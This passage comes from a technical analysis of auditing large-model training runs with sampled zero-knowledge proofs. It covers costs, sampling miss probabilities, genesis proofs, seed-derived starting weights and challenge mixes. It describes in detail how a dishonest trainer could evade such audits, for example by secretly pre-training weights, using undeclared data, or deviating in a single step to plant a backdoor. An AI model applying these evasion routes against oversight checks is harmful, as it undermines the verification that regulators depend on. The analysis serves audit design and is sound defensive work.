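| Wrong entries | Share of all entries | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 335,544 | 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 33,554 | 0.1% | 1% |
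| 3,355 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.000003% | 99.99% |

An auditor who wants the original guarantee for deviations of 0.1 per cent needs 46,052 samples, which takes ten times the work. Peigné and colleagues rely on the other roots and the network anchor as additional protection, and leave open how small a deviation could still benefit an attacker. This protection is weak against a trainer who alters a few thousand entries and then processes the altered values correctly, because all later roots and network traffic then agree with each other. Only a sample that hits an altered entry reveals the deviation.

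Peigné and colleagues take fewer samples from attention, only 500 outputs, because each one takes more computation to check. GPUs compute the attention scores in fast on-chip memory and never store them, so the scores can't be fingerprinted. To check one output entry, the checker must recompute one token's attention to up to 2,048 others. This takes about 262,000 multiply-adds, 16 times as many as for an entry of the query matrix. With 500 samples, the chance of missing a 1 per cent deviation is 0.7 per cent, rather than 10⁻²⁰.

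### From one multiply-add to $14,000

Each sampled entry of a matrix product costs as many multiply-adds as its sum has terms. For the query matrix, an entry of the forward product has 16,384 terms. An entry of the gradient that the layer passes back also has 16,384, and an entry of the weight gradient has 2,048, one per token. Together:

(16,384 + 16,384 + 2,048) × 4,605 samples × 90 constraints = 1.44 × 10¹⁰

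Peigné and colleagues do the same for the rest of the layer:

| Part of one layer | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Key and value matrices | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Attention, 500 samples | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Feed-forward activations | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Merkle paths | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Total | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

The model has 126 layers, which brings the step to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At the assumed speed of a million constraints per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs need about 25,400 seconds, or seven hours, which costs about $14,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The layers can be proved in parallel, so 16,384 GPUs would finish in about 25 minutes at the same cost. To join the layers, the checker confirms that each layer's output root is the next layer's input root. The zkVM then folds the separate proofs into one of about 200 KB, which the auditor can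 check on a laptop in milliseconds.

Nobody has measured the two main inputs to the cost estimate, which are the number of constraints per multiply-add and the proving speed. Peigné and colleagues think a multiply-add could take 50 to 150 constraints, so the proof would cost between $8,000 and $24,000. At a tenth of the assumed proving speed, it would cost $140,000.

The small figure for Merkle paths assumes six paths per sample, although an entry of the query matrix depends on 32,768 numbers. Six paths are enough if each leaf of the trainer's trees holds a whole row or column, as in the two-layer example. However, the backward pass reads by column the matrices that the forward pass read by row, and vice versa. If every number had its own leaf, the paths for a column of 16,384 numbers would need about 25 million constraints, compared with 1.5 million for the multiply-adds. The trainer can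 avoid this by fingerprinting each matrix twice, once by rows and once by columns, but that would roughly double the hashing during training.

The layer total also leaves out the network anchor. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking each sampled value against the anchor's root takes 2 to 8 million constraints, more than recomputing an entry of the query matrix. They expect these checks to stay under 5 per cent of the budget even if the auditor samples every tensor sent between machines, but the true share is probably higher. By their figures, 5 per cent would cover about 40 to 140 tensors at 4,605 samples each, and a model with 126 layers spread over many machines sends several tensors per layer.

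### Batches of millions of tokens

The 2,048 tokens in this calculation are one *microbatch*, a portion of the batch that a group of GPUs processes at a time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during the run.

Most of the price doesn't depend on this. A forward entry of the query matrix has 16,384 terms however many tokens there are, and 4,605 samples detect a 1 per cent deviation in a tensor of any size. But an entry of a weight gradient has one term for every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, the seven weight matrices of a layer need

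7 × 16,000,000 × 4,605 × 90 = 4.6 × 10¹³ constraints

for these sums alone. That makes the whole step about 225 times as expensive as the published estimate. The proof would take 66 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $3.3 million. Even with a batch of 4 million tokens, it would take 17 days and cost about $800,000.

The auditor could reduce this cost by sampling from the microbatches. GPUs compute a partial gradient for each microbatch and then add about 7,800 of these together, rather than summing all 16 million terms in one go. If the trainer commits to every partial gradient, the auditor can draw the 4,605 entries from all of them at once. Each entry then has only 2,048 terms, as in the published estimate. The checker must also confirm that the partial gradients add up to the total. This means opening and adding 7,800 values for each sampled weight, which takes about 12 million constraints per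 weight. The step then takes about 7.7 × 10¹³ constraints, or 21 hours and $42,000.

So the problem seems solvable at about three times the published cost, but the protocol would need another stage. The partial gradients of one step total more than 6 petabytes. Hashing them at 100 GB a second on each of 16,384 GPUs would take about four seconds, compared with about six for the training computation itself. Hashing would therefore be practical only when the trainer reruns a step the auditor has chosen, and the auditor would have to pick the entries afterwards. Rerunning a step of 16 million tokens takes only about 27 GPU-hours, or $54.

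Cheating in just one microbatch is still hard to detect by sampling from all of them. Suppose a trainer puts undeclared text into one microbatch and computes everything else correctly. Only one in 7,800 of the model's inputs then fails to match the declared data, and 4,605 samples miss the mismatch 55 per cent of the time.

For the published price of $14,000, an auditor could also have the trainer prove a single microbatch, but that proof can't show that the new weights are right, because the update depends on all 7,800 partial gradients. The price therefore fits better with a step that the auditor keeps small, as it can in a genesis proof, than with an ordinary step from the run.

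The cost of checking an attention output also grows in proportion to sequence length. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the run, which alone would raise the published price from $14,000 to about $25,000.

### Two million to one

Training on a microbatch of 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, at six per weight per token. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed Meta achieved, would finish in 12 seconds. Proving the microbatch takes 26 million GPU-seconds, about two million times as much GPU time, even though the proof recomputes only about one in 8,600 of the multiply-adds.

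Peigné and colleagues present their design as an answer to a much-quoted estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI development. They cite the report as saying that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 5 × 10⁵ times as expensive. Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. None of these relies on zero-knowledge proofs.

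Peigné and colleagues put their overhead about five orders of magnitude below that estimate, because the auditor has very little of the run proved. Per token covered, their proof costs about four times as much as the estimate. Covering all 15.6 trillion tokens in portions of 2,048 would take 7.6 billion proofs and cost more than $100 trillion. Ten full-step proofs cost about $140,000 and cover roughly a billionth of the tokens. How much an auditor can conclude from that share depends on how it samples the steps.

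### What existing provers have achieved

Several groups have built provers that cover part of this task. All use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole number of small units, so that the proof can use tests like Freivalds' and cover entire matrix products.

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved complete training updates for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Each update used a batch of 64 images and took less than a second to prove. ReLU was the difficult part because it doesn't consist of additions and multiplications. The trainer commits to the size and sign of each number that enters a ReLU, and a single equation then checks both the output and the gradient. Because this splits the computation into separately committed pieces, the trainer can stack similar operations from different layers and training steps and prove them together.

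Proofs for language models came later, and only for fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. The gradient has to pass back through the whole model, but the prover never needs the gradients of the frozen weights, which are the sums that make large batches so computationally demanding in pre-training.

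Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, added proofs that the training data stayed within declared quotas. Each single-step proof is about 220 KB and takes a laptop 7.6 milliseconds to check, which makes the proposal's figures for the auditor's side plausible. Their fixed-point arithmetic and approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. They don't say how large their model was, so their proving times are hard to compare with the others.

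| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A full training update | 10 million weights | Under 1 second, measured |
| zkLoRA, now called VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds, measured |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, measured |
| zkLLM | One forward pass | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds, measured |
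| Peigné and colleagues' design | A sample of one microbatch | 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, estimated |

The times given for VeriLoRA and zkLLM are their developers' own, as listed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which also reports its own tests of both systems. In those tests, VeriLoRA took 327 seconds to produce a proof for its largest model and another 47 seconds to check it, so an auditor can't assume that a check takes milliseconds. zkLLM took 47.8 seconds for one layer of a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, all 32 layers would take more than 25 minutes.

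VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. The survey measured ratios of 5,000 to 11,100. The highest ratio implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds, but an A100 GPU at full speed would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, so the proving and running times may not cover the same work. Either way, the ratio is far below two million, and these proofs cover whole matrix products instead of a sample.

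Most of that difference comes from proving floating-point arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues accept it because a fixed-point proof would describe a different computation from the one the GPUs performed. If a trainer used a fixed-point format from the start, a fixed-point proof would describe the real run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists this as an open problem because nobody knows whether large models would train as well that way.

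The riskiest part of the proposal is still the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic. Sun and colleagues have proved backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a network with ten million weights, though in fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they say in one passage that nobody has done this for a million weights. Their proposed million-weight test requires the proved gradients to match the GPU's results bit for bit.

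That test should be cheap to run. Even without sampling, checking the matrix products of a million-weight model on 100 tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ constraints. At the assumed speed, one GPU would finish in seven and a half hours, for $15. The hard part is building constraints that reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, including in attention. A working test would also provide the first measurements of the constraints per multiply-add and the proving speed, the two numbers on which the $14,000 figure depends.

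## The genesis proof: checking the first step from the committed starting weights

A trainer could publish the opening commitment without owning any GPUs. Peigné and colleagues describe it as only "a signed declaration of intent" until something ties it to physical work. The genesis proof does this once, at the start, with a single training step.

### The procedure

1. The trainer publishes the commitment to its specification, dataset and starting weights.
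2. The auditor draws random positions in the dataset and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer collects the data at those positions and runs one full step on it, while the network anchor fingerprints the traffic.
4. The trainer publishes the roots of the step's results, and the auditor draws the entries to check.
5. The trainer proves that the data came from the chosen positions, that the sampled entries follow the specification, and that the new weights match the first link of the public record.

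Peigné and colleagues mention the draw of dataset positions but no separate draw of entries. The auditor needs both draws, as it does for any roots that the trainer creates during a rerun. The auditor needs a fresh seed for these draws, because revealing the seed it committed for the whole run would show the trainer which later steps must be run honestly.

The trainer must not know the dataset positions until the commitment is public. Otherwise it could put real text at those positions and fill the rest of the dataset with placeholders. It could also compute the step beforehand with different software and replay the recorded traffic past the anchor. Once the commitment is public, the Merkle paths prevent the trainer from substituting other data.

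This is still a weak test of the dataset. The published figure covers 2,048 tokens, which may be a single entry. If it is, a trainer that held real data for only 90 per cent of its entries would pass nine times out of ten. The auditor could fix this with little extra computation by having the trainer open more positions without training on them. Checking each path and hashing its text takes roughly 20,000 constraints, so 4,605 positions would take one GPU about a minute and a half.

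### What one step establishes

A passing proof shows that the declared program runs from end to end and produces the declared results on committed data. If the trainer used a different activation function or a wider layer than declared, nearly every entry would change and the samples would reveal it. The proof also confirms the size of the model, which the auditor needs for a limit on computation.

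An honest trainer benefits too. If a bug in the converter makes the trainer's proofs fail, the trainer can still correct the specification and publish a new commitment at genesis, but not halfway through a $100 million run.

However, a trainer can pass this test and load a different program a second later, and the proof puts no bound on total computation.

The genesis proof may not cover a step of the real run. In the main description by Peigné and colleagues, the weights produced at genesis become the first link of the public record, so training continues from them. In their formal version, genesis is a separate test, and the real first step starts again from the committed starting weights, using the batch that the specification assigns to it. The auditor should insist that training continue from the weights produced at genesis, because this ties the proof to the run.

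Continuing would do the model little harm, because the first update is tiny. Meta raised the learning rate linearly to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rate at step 1 was therefore about 10⁻⁸, and Adam's first update moves each weight by roughly that much at most.

But such a small update is hard to check. BF16 numbers near 0.01 are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so a change of 10⁻⁸ is lost to rounding and nearly all the BF16 weights stay the same. If the roots covered only those weights, a trainer could skip the update and probably pass. FP32 numbers of that size are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so the change shows up in the FP32 master copy, and the genesis proof has to cover that copy too.

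### Where the starting weights came from

The starting weights are supposed to be random numbers, but the genesis proof accepts whatever weights the trainer committed, including weights from a model that is already trained.

Suppose a trainer wants to appear to stay below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It uses 9 × 10²⁴ on a secret run, commits the resulting weights as its starting point, and uses another 9 × 10²⁴ on the recorded run. The public record is flawless and shows a total below the threshold, but the model has received 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Choi and colleagues list this motive and a simpler one, which is that a trainer may want to save computation by copying somebody else's model.

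Hiding a model's origin can also hide a legal duty. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission presumes that a new model carries systemic risk if a developer made it by modifying a model with systemic risk so heavily that the developer became the new model's provider. The computation spent on the original model also counts when a developer compresses it or trains a smaller one to imitate it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

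The auditor could catch a trainer who simply passes off trained weights as the starting weights by asking for the loss of the genesis step, which the trainer has to compute for the proof anyway. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, its loss is close to ln(128,256) = 11.8. A trained model's loss is usually around 2. A careful cheat would scramble the last layer, making the loss look like an untrained model's while keeping most of the trained weights.

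Statistical tests on the weights have similar limits. Choi and colleagues warn that tests for randomness are loose enough for a trainer to choose convenient starting weights and still pass. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looks instead for traces of the original random seed, which remain detectable after training. It compares two models by feeding random vectors to each and looking for internal dimensions that are prominent in both. This could help show that a model descends from a known one, although the scores of related and unrelated models overlap. It couldn't identify a predecessor that the auditor has never seen.

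Earlier zero-knowledge provers have the same gap. For example, zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, also takes the starting weights as a committed input. The gap matters less for fine-tuning, as in the system by Akgül and colleagues, because fine-tuning is supposed to start from a trained model and the auditor only needs to know which one.

### Deriving the weights from a seed

The reliable solution is to leave the trainer no choice of starting weights. In their 2023 scheme, Choi and colleagues calculate a seed from the dataset:

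seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items of the dataset, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks to run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. The auditor repeats the calculation and rejects the run if the weights differ. To start from a trained model, a trainer would have to find a seed that generates exactly that model's weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights.

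A trainer could instead look for a seed from which honest training on a false dataset ends at the weights it wants to explain. The limit on *r* wouldn't stop this search, since changing one bit of the dataset gives a new set of seeds. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the search would still fail, because reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change what the network computes. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 405B, with 53,248 units, the number of possible orders has more than 228,000 digits. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any reordered version of a model, so they will almost never lead to the one the trainer needs.

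The argument assumes that the reordered versions lie far apart. This assumption fails for a network with a single linear layer, which reaches about the same weights from any starting point, and for data so simple that training always gives the same weights. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions are sufficient.

Peigné and colleagues plan to upgrade the genesis proof with V8, which would establish the origin of the weights within their own protocol. V8 still needs a public description of how the trainer initialised the model, a register that defines each accepted method exactly, and a fixed order for storing the weights. It also needs rules for converting random bits into numbers from a bell curve and for rounding those numbers to BF16. Otherwise, two software libraries can turn the same seed into different weights.

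Combining the two approaches looks straightforward. The commitment already contains a Merkle root of the dataset, so the trainer could hash that root with *r* to get the seed. The proof would then recompute a random sample of the starting weights and check them against the Merkle root of the weights. This requires a generator that can produce any single weight without first producing all the others.

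The check would be cheap to prove. If each weight needs 10,000 constraints, mostly for one SHA-256 hash, a proof covering 4,605 weights would take one GPU less than a minute. Ten samples would be enough to catch a trainer that had copied a whole model. Catching one that had copied only 0.01 per cent of the weights (about 40 million) would take 460,500 samples and cost about $2.60. The remaining obstacle is agreeing on the standard.

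Some trainers have good reason to start from an earlier model. They could prove where the starting weights came from with the last root of that model's audited record, and the auditor would add the earlier computation to the total.

### The price, and why a smaller batch barely lowers it

A genesis proof costs about $14,000, the estimated price of a full-step proof on 2,048 tokens. Peigné and colleagues list only about $1,000 in their cost summary, but that figure is for a "reduced-batch" proof. They say that a batch of 128 samples lowers the cost in proportion.

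The lower figure seems to come from counting tokens, since $14,000 × 128 / 2,048 = $875. But their own table of constraints doesn't support this, because among the sums for a weight matrix, only those for its gradient get shorter with fewer tokens. For the query matrix, going from 2,048 tokens to 128 reduces the total from 34,816 terms to 32,896, or by 5.5 per cent. Applying the same calculation to the whole layer gives:

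| Part of one layer | 2,048 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weight matrices | 1.34 × 10¹¹ | 1.29 × 10¹¹ |
| Attention | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Feed-forward activations | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Total constraints | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Price for all 126 layers | $14,000 | $10,500 |

Most of the saving comes from attention, and only because the shorter text gives each token fewer others to attend to. The weight gradients alone would save less than 3 per cent.

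The protocol also defines a sample as a dataset entry with its own Merkle path. If each entry holds 2,048 tokens, 128 samples contain 262,144 tokens. The sums in the weight gradients then become 128 times as long, and the price rises to about $64,000.

An auditor can make a genesis proof cheaper by checking fewer entries. With 437 samples per matrix product instead of 4,605, the chance of missing a deviation in 10 per cent of the entries is still only 10⁻²⁰. If the auditor also reduces the attention samples in the same proportion, from 500 to 47, the price falls to about $1,300. Checking fewer entries suits genesis better than later steps, because running the wrong program usually changes far more than 10 per cent of the entries.

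Peigné and colleagues say that a very small batch still exercises all the code paths, but 2,048 tokens would occupy only one group of GPUs. The step would therefore never add up gradients from different groups, and the anchor would capture little of the cluster's traffic.

Suppose the 16,384 GPUs form 128 groups. The auditor could give each group its own 2,048 tokens and sample from all their results. If the trainer commits to each group's partial gradient, as it would for a large batch, the proof would cost about $14,500, about 3 per cent more than for a single group. If one group ran different software, the chance of missing it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 4,605 samples and 3 per cent with 437. The extra $13,000 for the larger sample seems worth paying, since the auditor needs this proof only once.

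### Waiting for the result

The proof costs $14,000 whether the trainer makes it in seven hours on 1,024 GPUs or in about 25 minutes on 16,384. But if the training cluster stands idle in the meantime, its 16,384 GPUs cost $32,768 an hour at $2 each:

| Arrangement | Delay to training | Cost of the proof | Cost of idle or wasted training GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for 1,024 separate GPUs | 7 hours | $14,000 | $229,000 |
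| Wait for 4,096 separate GPUs | About 1¾ hours | $14,000 | $57,000 |
| Prove on the training cluster | About 25 minutes | $14,000 | None |
| Start training at once, prove on 1,024 separate GPUs | None | $14,000 | $229,000 if the proof fails |

Waiting for a small separate cluster is the worst choice because the idle GPUs cost $229,000, 16 times as much as the proof itself. A trainer that starts immediately loses that amount only if the proof fails. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the expected loss is about $11,000.

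Proving on the training cluster avoids even that risk, if the proving software runs well on so many GPUs. The delay is trivial compared with the length of the run, which would take about 67 days at the speed Meta achieved.

Peigné and colleagues place genesis before the public record begins, so starting the record before the genesis proof is finished would need an explicit rule. The trainer has the new weights within seconds and could publish their root immediately, but the proof takes hours. The auditor would accept the record provisionally and void all of it if the proof failed or missed its deadline, and would give up little by agreeing to this.

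The choice matters more if proving is slower than assumed. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the proof would take 70 hours on 1,024 GPUs, and waiting for it would waste $2.3 million, while the training cluster could finish the proof in just over four hours. Before publishing the commitment, a trainer can reduce the risk of an early start by rehearsing the whole procedure on positions it picks itself. A rehearsal costs as much as a genesis proof, and it would reveal most honest mistakes while the training cluster is still busy with other work.

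## In-training proofs: sampling steps during or after the run

A trainer that has passed the genesis proof can still change its program, its data or its learning rate at any later step. An in-training step proof checks part of one step against the public record. Proving takes far more compute than training, so the auditor can check only a small sample of steps.

### The audit seed and the frozen record

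A secret random number, the *audit seed*, determines the whole sample. The auditor commits to it before the run and reveals it only after freezing the record. The commitment also covers a second random number, so the trainer can't find the seed by trying candidates. The audit seed is separate from the seed in the training specification that shuffles the data.

Each link in the public record has this form:

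link(t) = H( link(t−1) ‖ root of the training state at step t ‖ traffic fingerprint at step t ‖ t )

A change to step 40,000 would therefore change every later link, including the last one, which the auditor signs to freeze the record.

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the function that derives the steps, layers and entries from the seed uses a separate label for each. Without the labels, the same number could determine both the step and the layer, and some combinations would never be sampled.

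The trainer could steal the seed at any time during the run, which lasts about 67 days for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Public randomness avoids this risk. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of outsourced fine-tuning that uses drand, a public service that issues random numbers at regular intervals. The auditor takes the first number issued after the record is frozen and hashes it together with the last link to get the seed. *OVIG* (2026) derives its seed in a similar way. Not even the auditor knows the sample in advance. But the trainer must be limited to one frozen record, since otherwise it could prepare several, wait for the random number and submit whichever suits it best.

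Xia and colleagues tried this on a miniature model trained for 20 steps, with a faked update at step 7. The public random number selected steps 6, 7 and 13. Step 7 failed the check, and the other two passed. Catching the fake was partly luck, because a sample of three steps out of 20 had only a 15 per cent chance of including step 7.

### What links one step to the next

Step 13 passed although its starting weights descended from a faked update. A check of one step takes the previous weights as given and asks only whether the new ones follow from them. Suppose a model has one weight, predicts that weight times the input, and learns at a rate of 0.1. The trainer cheats at step 2:

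| Step | Declared example (input, right answer) | Weight before | Correct weight after | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 9) | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 2.9 | 3.01 | 4 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A proof of step 3 starts from the published weight, 4, and correctly arrives at 3.6. The deviation changes every later weight, but only a proof of step 2 reveals it. The auditor therefore can't count later steps as further chances to catch it.

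The links ensure that a false history contains at least one false step. The root of the weights after step 2 is also the root of the weights before step 3, so the trainer can't end one step with one set of weights and start the next with another. Shared roots connect the layers within a step in the same way.

A protocol without such links is weaker. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to separate segments of a run, and the auditor samples them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could commit to segments from one run and hand in the model from another. To prevent this, the auditor would have to compare the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with the finished model.

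Peigné and colleagues describe the links as a chain from the starting weights to the final ones. The chain fixes the order of the steps, but the proofs cover only the sampled links.

### Four sizes of challenge

The auditor can ask about a whole step or a small part of it. Peigné and colleagues estimate the following times and prices on 1,024 GPUs:

| Challenge | What the trainer proves | Time | Price |
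|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | One published root follows from the neighbouring one, for instance through a matrix product | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, one direction | The forward or the backward pass of one layer | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers, one direction | The same for six consecutive layers, including the roots between them | 11 minutes | About $360 |
| Full step | All 126 layers, forward and backward | 7 hours | $14,000 |

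The maximum for a matrix product is $12, for the last feed-forward matrix, where each output entry is a sum of 53,248 terms. Based on the same constraint counts, the average over a layer's 21 matrix products is about $3.50. Challenges about activation functions or normalisation cost almost nothing.

A small challenge does not check its input root, just as a step proof does not check the earlier weights. If the trainer fabricated that input, the challenge still passes, and the auditor has to find the fault one operation earlier. A chain of six layers checks more operations. It can also span a whole group of layers on the same machines, so that the network anchor has an independent fingerprint of the values at the group's edge.

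Small challenges about the backward pass are also weak because the six roots per layer that the trainer publishes during the run don't cover gradients. When the auditor asks about the backward pass of a single layer, the trainer supplies the gradient that enters the layer from above. Unless that gradient crossed the network, the auditor has nothing in the record to check it against. The trainer could even invent a different gradient for each layer, and then there would be no false operation to find.

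A full-step proof avoids this problem because it follows the gradient all the way from the loss. For the smaller challenges, the trainer would have to publish one more root per layer during the run. The extra tensor is 67 MB for every 2,048 tokens, on top of the 275 MB the trainer already hashes, so the trainer would hash about a quarter more data.

### The chance of missing a deviation

Peigné and colleagues derive an upper limit on the miss probability by adding the probabilities of each way a false run could pass. In the formulas below, *T* is the number of steps in the run and *k* is the number in the sample. A share *a* of all steps deviates, a share *b* of the layers in a deviating step is wrong, and a share *c* of the entries in a wrong operation is wrong. The auditor checks *l* layers per step, *g* matrix products per layer and *e* entries per product.

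| How a false run could pass | Term | Value for 1,000 full-step proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer opens a root to a value it didn't commit | *T* × (chance of breaking a commitment) | Negligible |
| The sample contains no deviating step | (1 − *a*)ᵏ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The sample contains a deviating step, but none of its wrong layers | *k* × (1 − *b*)ˡ | 0, because the proof covers every layer |
| The sample contains a wrong operation, but none of its wrong entries | *k* × *l* × *g* × (1 − *c*)ᵉ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
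| The zkVM produces a valid proof of a false statement | (1 + *k*) × (chance for one proof) | Negligible |
| The trainer predicts the seed, or the auditor changes it | Sum of the two chances | Negligible |
| Somebody forges the auditor's signature, or the sampling function isn't random enough | Sum of the two chances | Negligible |

The values assume 1 per cent of the steps deviate and 1 per cent of the entries in a wrong operation are wrong. The 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ comes from Peigné and colleagues, and the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ follows from their formula with 126 layers, 21 matrix products and 4,605 entries. "Negligible" assumes that the cryptography works as expected. Peigné and colleagues give no combined figure for the cryptographic terms, but they conclude that the second row dominates, so in practice the audit fails when the sample contains no deviating step.

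Three of the formula's terms are too pessimistic. They add up the chances of an oversight at each sampled step, so they grow with *k* and make a larger sample look worse. But a cheating trainer has to escape detection at every deviating step in the sample. For attention, where the auditor checks only 500 entries, the formula gives more than 800 for the fourth row, far above the maximum of 1 for a probability. Multiplying the chances directly gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as for the matrix products.

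The second row is enough to calculate how often full-step proofs would catch a deviation:

| Share of steps that deviate | 10 proofs ($140,000) | 100 proofs ($1.4 million) | 500 proofs ($7 million) | 1,000 proofs ($14 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| One step in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

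If a trainer deviates in 1 per cent of the steps, ten proofs therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Even 1,000 proofs offer little protection against a single bad step, which is why Peigné and colleagues call the method "detection-grade". It reliably catches a trainer that cheats often, but not one that needs to cheat only once, for example to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off).

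The bottom row is optimistic for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The proposal assumes 100,000 steps, but at the 16 million tokens per step given in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 975,000 steps. A thousand proofs would then catch a single bad step only 0.1 per cent of the time. The other rows stay the same, but a trainer that used undeclared data in 0.1 per cent of the steps could train on 15.6 billion undeclared tokens and escape detection by 1,000 full-step proofs more than a third of the time.

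Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling formula on networks with up to 500,000 weights. They fabricated part of each training record and checked ten segments of 50 steps. With 10 per cent of the record fabricated, the formula's upper limit was 35 per cent of runs passing, and 31 to 49 per cent passed, depending on the type of network. With 30 per cent fabricated, the predicted figure was 3 per cent, and 2 to 4 per cent passed.

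In the worst group, 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, the sample missed the invented part, which happened more often than expected. In the other, the auditor checked a segment with invented steps, but the trainer had really computed the first 35 of its 50 steps. The arithmetic on these GPUs wasn't exactly repeatable, so the check had to tolerate small differences, and the error fell within the tolerance. The bit-exact determinism that Peigné and colleagues require would rule out this second kind of miss.

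### What $326,000 buys

Peigné and colleagues don't expect an auditor to buy 1,000 full-step proofs as a matter of routine. They suggest a mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Challenge | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, one direction | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers, one direction | 100 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 10 | $140,000 |
| Total | 10,610 | $326,000 |

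The $326,000 audit costs about 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. For the worst case, in which a trainer may cheat at anything and adapts to the audit, the paper budgets 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges, which cost $7 million to $14 million. The miss probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ applies to the $14 million audit, not the $326,000 one. According to the paper, the mix aims to cover different threats and doesn't follow from any single security bound.

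They don't calculate how often the mix would catch a deviation, but their numbers allow it. Suppose 1 per cent of the steps deviate and the auditor draws a new step for each challenge. Also suppose that the trainer has published the missing gradient roots. The chance of detection then depends on how much of a deviating step is wrong:

| What is wrong in a deviating step | 10,000 one-operation challenges ($120,000) | The whole mix ($326,000) | 23 full-step proofs ($322,000) |
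|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation in every layer | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 21% |
| Every operation in one of the 126 layers | 55% | 63% | 21% |
| One matrix product in one layer | 4% | 17% | 21% |

The cheap challenges are very effective against a deviation that affects the whole model, such as running all the arithmetic at a lower precision than declared. They also catch more than half of deviations confined to a single layer. If only one matrix product is wrong, the auditor would do better to spend all the money on full-step proofs, though that would catch only 21 per cent of such deviations. A thousand full-step proofs would catch 99.996 per cent of deviations in all three cases.

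Many plausible deviations leave nearly every operation correct. If a trainer feeds in undeclared text, all the matrix products are correct for that input, and only the check of the input against the dataset fails. If the trainer uses a learning rate other than the declared one, only the weight update is wrong. Challenges drawn at random from all operations would usually miss both deviations.

The auditor can aim cheap challenges at these places instead. It could draw 1,000 steps and ask the trainer to prove, for a few positions in each, that the first layer's input came from the declared data. Even at $12 a step, this would cost $12,000. If the trainer had replaced the whole batch in 1 per cent of the steps, these challenges would catch it with 99.996 per cent probability, the same as 1,000 full-step proofs. The weight update is harder to check this way, because the trainer could invent a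 gradient that explains the false update. For that check, the public record would also need roots for the weight gradients.

The auditor can also choose steps that look suspicious. Peigné and colleagues let the auditor pick a step based on the roots published so far, but roots look like random numbers, so they don't help the auditor choose. Xia and colleagues have the trainer also report the loss and the size of the weight update at every step, and they sample unusual steps more heavily. They tested this by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps, five of which deviated.

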